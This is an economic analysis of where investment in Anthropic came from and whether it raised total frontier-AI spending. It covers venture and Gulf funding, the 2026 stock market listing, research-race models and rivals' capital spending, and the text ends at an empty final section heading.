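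Traditional venture firms could not have supplied such sums. Uber raised roughly $20 billion in total as a private company, and Facebook raised $2.4 billion. Menlo Ventures had already reached its limits in 2024, when it pooled money from many small investors in a $750 million fund to buy Anthropic shares. People who join a single-company fund have chosen that company over anything else they could own, including public stocks and property.

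The later rounds brought in more investors that mostly own listed shares, bonds, buildings and established businesses. They included mutual fund managers such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Capital Group, private equity firms such as Blackstone and TPG, the infrastructure investor Brookfield and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Some of them had also bought start-up shares for years.

GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, led Anthropic's Series G after joining its Series F. GIC called the investment an example of its "lifecycle investment approach", which means backing companies at every stage of their growth. It could therefore have put the money into an unusually wide range of companies. OpenAI did not name GIC among the investors in its March round. Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, backed both Anthropic and OpenAI.

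Venture firms, which have to invest in start-ups, had fewer options. If Anthropic had refused money from Lightspeed or General Catalyst, most of it would probably have gone to companies that build products on other developers' models, or to start-ups outside AI. That would have changed which start-ups grew but would not have funded another frontier model.

The Edinburgh asset manager Baillie Gifford, which joined Series F, wrote in *Anthropic: why we are backing the AI frontrunner* (2025) that it had talked to leading AI companies for years but stayed "on the sidelines" because it doubted that developers of AI models could keep a lasting advantage. It invested once Anthropic's profit margins had improved, its coding tool was selling well and more large businesses were using Claude. The article is marketing for Baillie Gifford's clients, so it presents the decision as careful and well timed.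 But these reasons were particular to Anthropic, and OpenAI had been available for years without persuading the firm, so Baillie Gifford would probably have stayed out of frontier AI for longer if Anthropic had refused its money.

Scottish Mortgage, a £10 billion trust that Baillie Gifford manages, bought its first Anthropic shares in August 2025 (Baillie Gifford, 2026). In October its managers said they had paid for a group of new investments by selling their shares in the furniture seller Wayfair and the investment company Kinnevik and trimming their holdings in Amazon, Nvidia, Tesla and others (Scottish Financial Review, *Scots Mortgage bets big on AI with portfolio changes*, 2025). The money for the Anthropic stake probably came from the same sales.

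The investors who bought the trust's Amazon and Nvidia shares in effect supplied the money for Anthropic, and they might otherwise have bought almost anything.

By early 2026 the trust's managers had become more interested in AI and were asking whether they owned enough of it, according to Trustnet's *Scottish Mortgage worries about its AI exposure*. A refusal then might have led them to look for other AI investments, but many of those would have been existing shares in listed companies. Baillie Gifford also owned part of SpaceX, according to City AM's *Baillie Gifford in line for Anthropic windfall*, so it gained an indirect stake in a rival developer when SpaceX bought xAI in 2026.

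### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic was slower to accept money from Gulf governments. According to The American Bazaar, CNBC reported that Anthropic had declined Saudi money. Particle's *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* dates the refusal to 2024, when an arm of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala became the largest buyer of the FTX estate's Anthropic shares. If the Saudi investors wanted those shares, Anthropic lost no funding by refusing them, because the money would have gone to the estate.

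In July 2025 Amodei told staff, in a message that WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would enrich "dictators". He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* pointed out. He now justified seeking Gulf investment by the amount of money available. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes his estimate that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and his warning: "Without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier."

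Anthropic had raised roughly $16 billion by then, and the Gulf offered about six times that amount. Taken at face value, the memo implies that Amodei did not expect other investors to fully replace the Gulf's money. In that case, Gulf investment would have increased Anthropic's total funding, not just changed who owned its shares.

Amodei had a reason to stress the need, since the memo defended a decision that many staff were likely to dislike. He also wrote that staying at the frontier would be harder, which is weaker than saying it would be impossible.

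Anthropic's later rounds suggest that it needed Gulf money less than Amodei had feared. When Series F closed about six weeks after the memo, the Qatar Investment Authority was the only Gulf state fund among the 22 investors that Anthropic named. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor set up to invest in AI, co-led Series G, and the Qatari fund took part again. In Series H, MGX was the only Gulf state fund named and wasn't among the ten investors that led the round, yet Anthropic raised $65 billion. The company didn't disclose how much either fund invested, and a single Gulf investment can be very large. But by Series H, investors wanted more shares than Anthropic was selling, so it could probably have replaced both funds. The memo is better evidence about its need for Gulf money in the summer of 2025, before that demand appeared.

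MGX exists to invest in AI and co-led the venture part of OpenAI's March round a few weeks after it co-led Series G. It is among the investors in these rounds most likely to have given a rival more money if Anthropic had turned it down. Much more of the Qatar Investment Authority's money might have gone outside AI, because it is a general fund that also buys property and listed companies. Particle reported that Anthropic wanted the Gulf deals to be purely financial, with little influence for the investors. A fund investing on those terms has no chips to sell or cloud contract to protect, so it would choose among rival developers mainly on their price and prospects.

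### A range for the whole group

Anthropic has not published how much each fund invested, so the shares in this table are guesses based mainly on the lead investors. The other columns give the fraction of each group's money that would have gone to another frontier developer if Anthropic had refused it.

| Type of investor | Share of the money | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds that also backed a rival, including MGX | 50% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
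| Venture firms that backed only Anthropic | 15% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Asset managers, state funds and others with no known stake in a rival | 35% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Whole group | 100% | 9% | 21% | 36% |

The first row matters most. Its low figure of 15% fits the resale market of April 2026, where buyers had cash but left OpenAI shares unsold. Its high figure of 50% fits funds that had set aside money for AI developers and would have accepted any that was available. The middle figure gives more weight to the resale evidence, which shows what buyers did when they could not get what they wanted. It also allows for the possibility that large funds may be keener than small buyers to own part of some frontier developer.

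A displacement share between 10% and 35% therefore seems reasonable, with about 20% most likely. Rivals would then have received between $9 billion and $32 billion of the roughly $90 billion total. The upper figure is more than three times what venture investors put into OpenAI's March round, so OpenAI or xAI would have had to sell far more shares to funds than OpenAI chose to sell that spring.

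## Where did the money raised on the stock market come from?

Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in one week in November 2026, compared with about $141 billion in the previous five and a half years. About $91.6 billion came from the stock market listing, at $83 a share, and $26.0 billion from the private placement with seven technology companies. Probably only about a tenth of the $91.6 billion would otherwise have reached a rival developer, because stock market investors mostly buy existing shares from each other, which gives companies no cash.

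Google supplied about $10 billion of the placement, and IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Nvidia was expected to supply another $10 billion. That would leave about $6 billion to come from AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. All seven companies sell to the AI industry, so they might well have put this money into other AI customers or their own factories.

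### How buyers find the cash

Nobody has published a breakdown of how the public buyers paid. They had four main options.

| Source of cash | What happens | Effect on other AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Selling other shares | Another investor pays for those shares | Lower share prices, if AI shares are the ones sold |
| Idle cash | Money leaves bank accounts and money market funds | None directly |
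| Borrowing | A bank or broker lends against shares the buyer owns | None at first, but a price fall can force the buyer to sell |
| Index funds' existing holdings | The fund sells a little of everything else in the index | Slightly lower prices for large listed companies |

As with Scottish Mortgage's earlier sales of Amazon and Nvidia shares, the cash comes from whoever buys what the fund sells. That buyer may have sold something too, but the chain of sales ends with someone who had money to spare.

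There was plenty of spare money in 2026. Money market funds, which hold cash in safe short-term loans, had almost $7.9 trillion, according to 董's *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*. 汪's *超级IPO潮是否让美股“消化不良* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley strategist's estimate that US companies pay their shareholders about $1.7 trillion a year in dividends and buybacks. At that rate, shareholders receive $91.6 billion about every 20 days. When they spend a bank's dividend on new Anthropic shares, that money enters frontier AI from outside.

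ARK Invest, a fund manager that publishes its trades daily, used several of these sources. *Cathie Wood Sold Nvidia and Bought $78 Million of Anthropic at IPO* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that ARK bought 934,968 Anthropic shares on the first day, worth $77.6 million at the offer price. It also sold $5.0 million of Nvidia, $2.9 million of the drug maker Eli Lilly and $4.1 million of cryptocurrency funds. These sales would have covered 15% of the purchase, so most of the money came from cash or earlier sales, some of them also of Nvidia shares. ARK kept its existing stake in OpenAI. By 23 November it had spent nearly $146 million on Anthropic while continuing to cut its crypto holdings, according to *Ark Shifts $146M From Staking ETFs Into Anthropic* (Jones, 2026).

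Small investors supplied little of the money. Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* that individuals traded about $772 million of the shares on the first day. That was the most for any debut since at least 2012, but less than 1% of what the listing raised. Only 0.2% of people who manage their own investments at Vanguard bought any shares, and the typical buyer spent about $1,950. Much of this trading was between investors, and Anthropic received none of that money.

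Index funds copy a list of companies and must buy whatever joins it. Anthropic will enter the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December. JPMorgan expects this to create more than $12 billion of demand for the shares, according to 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026). Other estimates are about half that. 中财网's *Anthropic纳入纳指100 被动买入或远不及预期* (2026) explains that Nasdaq limits the weight of companies with few shares available to trade, which would give Anthropic about 0.8% of the index. Funds with more than $800 billion track the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), and 0.8% of $800 billion is $6.4 billion, which fits the lower estimates.

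Index funds will buy from existing shareholders a month after Anthropic received its money. They may still have helped the listing, since a hedge fund could buy at $83 knowing that index funds would soon have to buy too.

### Did buyers sell other AI shares to make room?

AI shares fell sharply that autumn, and some analysts blamed the listing. Hideyuki Ishiguro, a strategist at Nomura Asset Management, wrote that one cause might be that investors were selling technology shares to buy Anthropic's, according to 金融界's *Anthropic史上最大IPO来袭！科技股抛售压力或随上市落地而缓解* (2026). He thought the mood might improve once the listing was over.

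| Date (2026) | Anthropic | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Preparing to list | Nvidia reaches its record high |
| 27 October | Has just published its filing | Technology shares rise |
| 19 November | Opens at $111.50, closes at $97.17 | Nvidia falls 3.3% |
| 20 November | Falls 8.5% to $88.91 | Nvidia falls 14%, AMD more than 13%, the Nasdaq Composite 5.3% |
| 30 November | Joins the MSCI indexes | The Nasdaq Composite is about 14% below its October high, after being 17.9% below on 20 November |
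| 3 December | Closes at $121.04 | |

The timing suggests that investors selling other shares to buy Anthropic's caused at most a small part of the sell-off. The offering closed on 20 November, and US share sales take one business day to settle, so investors who needed to sell shares to pay for their allocation had to do so by the 19th. The worst day of the sell-off came after that. Anthropic's shares also fell that day, whereas investors switching from Nvidia to Anthropic would have pushed Nvidia's price down and Anthropic's up.

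News of the listing also tended to lift other AI shares. Hedgeweek's *AI stocks rally as Anthropic IPO filing revives technology trade* (2026) linked the rise in AI shares on 27 October to Anthropic's filing. Nasdaq futures rose nearly 2% on the morning of the first trading day, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Prices should have fallen both times if traders had mainly expected the listing to take money from other technology companies.

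Investors had many other reasons to sell. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) listed the sudden exit of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a reported investigation into Nvidia's accounting, tighter credit, possible new limits on chip exports, and votes in the midterm elections to halt data centre construction. Investors also worried about rising interest rates and whether AI spending would pay off. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% while the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 11.6%, so most of Nvidia's fall must have had causes specific to Nvidia or the chip industry.

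Amazon and Alphabet fell too, but Amazon was down only about 2% early on 20 November, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* (2026). Both own large stakes in Anthropic, so some investors may have sold shares in the two companies because they could now buy Anthropic directly. But a fall in Anthropic's price also makes those stakes worth less, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

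Some investors surely sold AI shares to buy Anthropic, as ARK did. Prices alone cannot show how many, because a small amount of selling can move a price a lot when few people want to buy.

### What a lower share price costs a rival

When a fund sells Alphabet shares to another investor, Alphabet has as much money for Gemini as before. The sale matters to Alphabet only if it lowers the share price and Alphabet later wants to sell new shares.

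On the day Anthropic began trading, Alphabet's shares were about 30% below their high, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Debut and What It Means for AI Spending* (2026). To raise $40 billion at that price, Alphabet would have to issue 43% more shares than at the high (1 divided by 0.7). If investors selling Alphabet shares to buy Anthropic's caused one percentage point of the fall, Alphabet would have to issue 1.4% more shares because of them (0.71 divided by 0.70), worth about $570 million. That is unlikely to be enough to make Alphabet cancel a data centre.

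Companies that borrow face a similar problem. econjared, in *updating our ai bubble call*, quotes a Bloomberg report that AI companies had sold about $335 billion of debt worldwide by July, and that a large bond sale by Amazon had pushed down the price of other technology companies' bonds. New bond sales can therefore raise borrowing costs for similar companies, at least for a while.

### How much new stock can investors absorb?

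The investment firm GMO expects a much larger effect. Its co-head of asset allocation, Ben Inker, argues that people can buy shares of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI only by selling other shares. He says that in the past, the US market's return was about 4 percentage points lower in a given year for each 1% that new listings added to the market's value, according to 龙's *GMO高管：股票超供和AI基建放缓，将共同引爆这轮AI泡沫*. Inker expects the three companies to add 6% to 7.5% within about a year, compared with the 2.5% to 4% that new listings added in 1999 and 2000.

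Inker's 6% figure includes far more than the money companies raise. Goldman Sachs put all US share issues in 2026 at $675 billion to $700 billion, or about 1% of the market, which implies a market of just under $70 trillion. The shares sold in Anthropic's listing and placement, worth $119.5 billion, equal 0.17% of that. Under Inker's rule, they would lower the year's return by 0.7 percentage points. To reach 6%, he must be counting most of the three companies' existing shares, which their owners can sell later.

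GMO later forecast a fall of 15% to 20% over 30 months, assuming that holders eventually sell about 35% of SpaceX's shares and 40% of Anthropic's. The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026) also quotes a different explanation from Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, who called the wave of new shares "a symptom of overpricing". Companies sell shares when prices are high, and high prices often fall later anyway. If Lamont is right, Inker's historical pattern overstates how much new listings depress the market.

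The large banks were less worried. Goldman noted that share issues equal to 1% of the market matched the yearly average from 2015 to 2019, and expected companies to buy back more than $1.3 trillion of their own shares in 2026. Deutsche Bank found that waves of new shares usually come with rising markets, though returns eventually weaken. But Goldman and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's listing, and Deutsche Bank also worked on it, so all three earned fees from the new shares their strategists said investors could absorb. GMO also has an interest, because it sells funds that hold unusually large amounts of Japanese stock (GMO, 2026).

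US nonfinancial companies issued $612.8 billion more stock than they bought back, at an annual rate, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures in International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026). In 2023 they bought back $602.9 billion more than they issued. Investors as a group used to receive cash from these companies and now supply it, so new share issues are more likely to compete with each other for money than they were a few years ago.

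### SpaceX, OpenAI and the order of listings

SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026. It also borrowed $25 billion less than two weeks later, according to Tanner's investor letter for the third quarter of 2026. Five months after SpaceX listed, Anthropic received nearly $500 billion of orders for an $81.3 billion offering, compared with more than $250 billion of orders for SpaceX's $75 billion offering. Both order totals are unreliable because investors may order more shares than they want, but Anthropic also priced its shares above the planned range in a falling market. This suggests that investors did not have a fixed sum for AI listings, since SpaceX's fundraising should then have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

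SpaceX may even have made Anthropic's listing easier. Index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX listed, and a company can now enter the Nasdaq-100 after only 15 trading days on the exchange, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Entry used to take months. OpenAI can benefit from the same rules.

OpenAI had been aiming to list in September 2026, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day. 汪 reported that by early July it was considering waiting until 2027, because technology shares had become more volatile and SpaceX's shares had weakened after their debut. That was more than four months before Anthropic listed. OpenAI knew that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and may not have wanted to compete with it, but the weakening of SpaceX's shares is the better documented reason for the delay.

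Anthropic's share price could help or hurt OpenAI in 2027. At the close on 3 December, the market valued Anthropic at $1.58 trillion, well above the $1 trillion valuation that OpenAI's managers had hoped for in the summer. That makes OpenAI's target easier to defend. But investors who once had to wait for OpenAI to list before they could buy shares in a frontier developer can now buy Anthropic's, and may want a lower price for OpenAI's.

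The larger threat to OpenAI's listing comes from share sales by Anthropic's employees and early investors. They can sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December, worth about $37 billion at $121 each, and more over the next year. If holders eventually sell 40% of the company, as GMO assumes, buyers will need about $630 billion at the 3 December valuation. None of that money will go to Anthropic, but buyers might otherwise have spent some of it on new OpenAI shares. The sellers could put their proceeds into OpenAI, though many will want to have less invested in AI after years with most of their wealth in one company.

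### How much would have gone to a rival?

OpenAI was the main rival selling new shares in November, and its private round fell $19 billion short of its original target. The listing probably caused only part of that shortfall, because OpenAI had other problems and many funds that buy listed shares can hold few private ones. If the listing caused a third of the shortfall, 7% of the $91.6 billion would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. A reasonable guess for the total displaced from all rivals is 10%, which allows a little for shares that Alphabet, Meta and others might have sold at better prices without the listing.

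Without the listing, Anthropic could probably have replaced only part of this money. It had raised $65 billion privately in May, and might have managed another $40 billion in November. If that money had come from outside frontier AI, the net addition would be:

**91.6 × (1 − 0.10) − 40 = $42 billion**

The result is −$9 billion if private investors would have supplied the full $91.6 billion, which seems unlikely so soon after Series H and in a falling market.

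Anthropic has not yet spent most of this money on compute. After the listing it had roughly $250 billion, including what it already held, and a panellist on the investment programme *Halftime Report* described this sum as a backstop for AI infrastructure spending. Until Anthropic has to pay its bills, it will probably keep much of the money in short-term securities, similar to those held by the money market funds where some of its new shareholders had kept their savings.

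## Does one more frontier developer raise the industry's total spending?

Anthropic's effect on total spending depends on how rivals react to it, as well as on where its investors would otherwise have put their money. OpenAI or Google may buy more compute to keep up with Claude, or less because Claude has taken their customers. Anthropic's revenue also now exceeds its compute bill, so its spending depends much less on investors than it did. Theory and evidence both suggest that Anthropic has raised total spending on frontier AI. But the largest technology companies had almost doubled their capital spending before Anthropic was big enough to influence it much.

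### Two models of a race

Economists have studied research races since the 1970s. In the model that Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, set out, several identical firms pursue the same discovery, and the first to make it wins a prize. Each firm decides at the start how much to spend, x. Spending more raises its success rate, h(x), which is roughly its chance of making the discovery in a given year. Its expected profit is:

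**W × h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x**

W is the value of the prize on the day someone wins it, a is the combined success rate of the firm's rivals, and r is the discount rate, which makes a later prize worth less.

Loury found that a firm responds to a new rival by spending more only if its own success rate is higher than its rivals' combined success rate plus the discount rate. Two or more identical firms can never meet this condition, so each of them spends less as rivals join. The first discovery still comes sooner, because more firms are looking for it.

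Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption. Their firms keep paying x every year until somebody wins. Leaving out any fixed cost, the expected profit becomes:

**(W × h(x) − x) / (a + r + h(x))**

A new rival still lowers each firm's chance of winning, but the race also ends sooner, so each firm pays for less time. That makes a high rate of spending more affordable, so each firm now spends more as rivals join.

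Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and the discount rate is 10% a year. Let the success rate be 0.1 times the square root of spending in billions of dollars, so that spending $9 billion gives a success rate of 0.3.

| Number of developers | Loury: each spends at the start ($ billion) | Loury: total ($ billion) | Lee and Wilde: each spends per year ($ billion) | Lee and Wilde: total per year ($ billion) |
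|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 12.9 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 31.6 | 16.7 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 35.5 | 18.7 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 99.9 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 39.6 | 20.8 | 124.9 |

Under Loury's assumption, a third developer spends $10.5 billion, but the other two each cut their spending by $1.8 billion, so the total rises by $7.0 billion. Under Lee and Wilde's assumption, the other two each add $3.8 billion a year, and total yearly spending almost doubles. But the race is also shorter, so expected spending over the whole race rises by only 14%, from $36 billion to $41 billion.

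The effect also depends on how many developers are already competing. A sixth developer raises total spending by 4% under Loury's assumption and by 25% under Lee and Wilde's. In 2021 Anthropic joined a small field led by OpenAI and DeepMind. By 2026 Meta, xAI, Amazon and several Chinese companies were also training large models, so removing Anthropic from the 2026 field would probably change the total less than removing it from the 2021 field.

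Real developers fall between the two assumptions. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments for years, regardless of which developer is ahead, which resembles paying at the start. But about half of its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 came from short-term contracts, which resemble Lee and Wilde's yearly payments.

The prize is fixed in both models, but it would grow if a third developer brought in new customers. In the example with payment at the start, a prize of $116 billion would be enough to keep the original two developers spending $12.3 billion each. A fairly small expansion of the market can therefore cancel the discouraging effect of a new rival.

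### When a new rival matters most

AI developers also race repeatedly. They release new models every few months, and the loser of one round can win the next. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys many models of competition and research and concludes that no single prediction holds in all of them. In some, total research spending rises with the number of firms even though each firm spends less. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, from *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the total does not change. Delbono and Lambertini simulated a single race model and found that as the market became less concentrated, industry effort rose, fell, or rose and then fell, depending on the parameter values.

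In some of the models in Gilbert's survey, firms build up experience. A leader can then ignore a newcomer that is far behind, while firms at about the same level compete hardest. If AI works this way, OpenAI had little reason to spend more because of Anthropic in early 2022, when Anthropic had no product, and much more reason in 2026, when Claude was among the strongest models and investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI.

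Gilbert also describes economist Kenneth Arrow's argument about inventions that make a product cheaper to produce. A monopolist gains less from such an invention than a competitive firm does, because the new profits partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. Gilbert finds that similar reasoning can apply to new products, most clearly when they make the old ones obsolete. Google's delay in releasing DeepMind's chatbot may be an example, since a chatbot could replace many ordinary searches. A serious competitor removes this reason to wait, since the old profits are in danger anyway. But OpenAI had already removed it for Google by releasing ChatGPT, so Anthropic could add little to this effect.

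*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which competition can either encourage or discourage innovation. When two firms are level, tougher competition reduces the profit from staying level, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead. A firm that has fallen behind already earns little, so tougher competition mainly reduces its reward for catching up, and it invests less. When competition is weak, firms are level in most industries, and more competition increases innovation. When competition is intense, leaders pull ahead quickly, so most industries have a firm that has fallen behind, and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation plotted against competition therefore forms an inverted U.

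The evidence came from British firms' patents and profit margins. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, report that patenting was highest in industries with a margin of about 5%. Innovation can itself change a firm's margin, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at policy changes that affected competition, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same inverted U. Later studies found a negative relation between competition and innovation in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. Griffith and Van Reenen concluded that the inverted U had held up reasonably well and that the relation is more often positive than negative. Their assessment is not fully independent, because Griffith also worked on the 2005 study.

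Frontier AI is hard to place on the curve. Nolan reported that Anthropic's operating margin was 15% in the third quarter of 2026, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. In the British data, more competition is associated with more innovation in industries with margins that high. OpenAI's heavy losses would put it on the other side of the peak, but Aghion and colleagues did not design their measure for companies that deliberately lose money to grow.

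### Economics papers on the AI race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled developers that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each developer divides its compute between research, safety and serving customers. A developer improves its odds of winning by moving faster, and takes into account only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, each developer puts 11% of its compute into research when there are two developers, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum allowed, when there are four.

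These percentages are illustrative, because Gan chose the settings so that three developers would pick 50%. In the main version, the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, research shares can fall rather than rise as developers join.

Gan's model also can't determine how much developers spend in total, because it assumes that each one has the same growing stock of compute whatever its rivals do, so a new developer always adds to total compute. A 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as Gan describes it, has a similar limit because it assumes a fixed pool of resources. In that paper, splitting the pool among more developers shifts resources toward speed.

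*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) argues that when rewards rise steeply with a model's ability, firms invest as much as they can afford, and most never earn the money back. If OpenAI and xAI behave this way, only the money they can raise or earn limits their spending, so every dollar of investment or revenue that Anthropic takes from them would cut their spending by about a dollar. The argument fits Alphabet before 2026 less well, because the company was still buying back its own shares.

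### How Anthropic could have raised rivals' spending

Rivals may spend more to match Anthropic's products, most likely in coding. Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex, that April. By the summer of 2026, traders were crediting Codex with part of the recovery in OpenAI's share price. OpenAI may well have put more people and compute into Codex because Claude Code was selling so well. But OpenAI had introduced a code-writing model, also called Codex, in 2021, before Anthropic had anything to sell, so it would surely have offered coding tools without Anthropic, though perhaps somewhat later.

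Executives, however, usually say they are spending to meet customer demand. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected what the largest technology companies told investors in October. Andy Jassy called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that businesses wanted to run more of their AI work in Amazon's cloud. Fitzgerald also counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence and found no mentions at Amazon or Google. Investors prefer to hear about customers, so executives have a reason to play down any race. But Anthropic is one of the largest of those customers, so the demand executives cite includes demand from Anthropic.

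Increased spending by Anthropic's existing customers is the best evidence that it enlarged the market. Its revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of this revenue came from tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Few of them could have been spending eight times their old Claude budget with other developers, so switching from rivals can't explain most of the growth.

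Some of this money would still have gone to other developers if Claude had not existed. A company that began paying in 2026 for AI to write its software might have bought Codex or a Google tool instead. But Pau reported that even Anthropic underestimated the demand. Its rivals may have been just as slow to see how large this market was, in which case they would have learned this from Claude's success.

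Anthropic's revenue would also have reassured investors, because it was among the strongest signs that businesses would pay for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment in larger models if AI does not bring in enough revenue. Training compute had been growing fivefold a year, and the report says that growth is likely to slow substantially without continued investment. Technology shares rose after Anthropic published its accounts in October, which fits this explanation. Any reassurance was brief, since the shares fell heavily in November even though the stock market listing had succeeded.

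### Did the companies selling to Anthropic raise their plans most?

The four largest spenders all raised their capital spending plans during 2026. The table uses the plans that Fitzgerald collected. Where a plan is a range, the percentages are calculated from its midpoint.

| Company | Plan for 2026, made in January ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($ billion) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
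| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 10% |
| Google | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | 11% |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 135 to 145 | 12% |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (estimate) | 170 | Up to 21% |

Amazon and Google signed very large contracts with Anthropic in the spring, while Meta builds data centres mainly for its own products. All three companies raised their spending plans by about the same percentage. If Anthropic's orders had been the main reason for the increases, Amazon's and Google's plans should have grown faster than Meta's.

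This comparison is weaker than it looks. Chips were in short supply, so Amazon and Google may not have been able to build much more in 2026 however large Anthropic's orders were. Both companies expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and part of that will be for Anthropic. Meta may also have raised its planned spending partly to compete with Claude.

Actual spending slightly strengthens the case that cloud customers mattered. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending rose 118% from a year earlier at Amazon, 114% at Google and 80% at Meta. Anthropic's orders probably explain some of the gap, but so do orders from OpenAI and thousands of ordinary businesses. Amazon's total also includes warehouses, robots and satellites.

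### How Anthropic could have lowered rivals' spending

Every customer who chooses Claude over ChatGPT leaves OpenAI with less money for compute. In the autumn, OpenAI cut its revenue forecast by about $5 billion a quarter, equal to 29% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Some of the missing sales probably went to Anthropic, but OpenAI may also have lost customers to Google or cheaper open models, or been too optimistic.

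Competition also lowers prices. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5% of its second-quarter revenue. If rivals made similar cuts, all of them had less to spend per unit of work sold. But lower prices also lead customers to use more AI, and Anthropic's total revenue still rose 47% that quarter.

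Anthropic can also make capital more expensive for its rivals. Its listing, for example, probably caused part of OpenAI's fundraising shortfall in November. Amazon, Google and Meta were hardly affected while they were paying for data centres out of their own profits, but by the third quarter of 2026 all three were spending more cash than they brought in. Together with Microsoft, they had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier.

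These companies now depend more on lenders and shareholders, so competition for capital could begin to slow their spending. There was little sign of this by the end of October. Fitzgerald thought the four would probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, and Jassy told investors that Amazon could fund its plan. Technology shares fell sharply a few weeks later, which may have changed those plans.

### Customers now cover the compute bill

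Investors' money paid for most of Anthropic's early compute, so it was reasonable to ask where that money would otherwise have gone. That changed quickly in 2026.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute costs ($ billion) | Revenue for each dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | | | About $0.50 |
| October to December 2025 | | | Less than $0.70 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | About 3.4 | About $1.40 |
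| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.07 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.71 |

The figures for early 2026 come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals in Rijo and Zinner.

In the third quarter, revenue covered 97% of Anthropic's total operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Those expenses included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, revenue would have covered all the remaining expenses.

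The formula for the net addition starts from an investment, so applying it to each funding round leaves out spending that customers pay for. For that, we need to know where the customers' money would otherwise have gone. Suppose half of the $17.0 billion would have gone to rival developers, and that they would have spent the same share of it on compute as Anthropic did, 58%. Rivals' compute spending would then have been $4.9 billion higher without Anthropic (8.5 × 0.58). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, so its presence added $5.0 billion in the quarter:

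**9.9 − 4.9 = $5.0 billion**

If four-fifths of the revenue would have gone to rivals, the addition falls to about $2 billion. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so rivals' products may be fairly close substitutes, which favours the lower figure, though growth in existing customers' spending favours the higher one. Neither figure includes any spending by rivals to keep up.

Investors still influence spending that customers pay for. Without the money invested in 2022 and 2023, Anthropic might have had no Claude to sell in 2026. Anthropic's unspent money also matters, because a supplier is more willing to build data centres for a customer that holds about $250 billion than for one that relies on each month's sales.

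### What the timing can show

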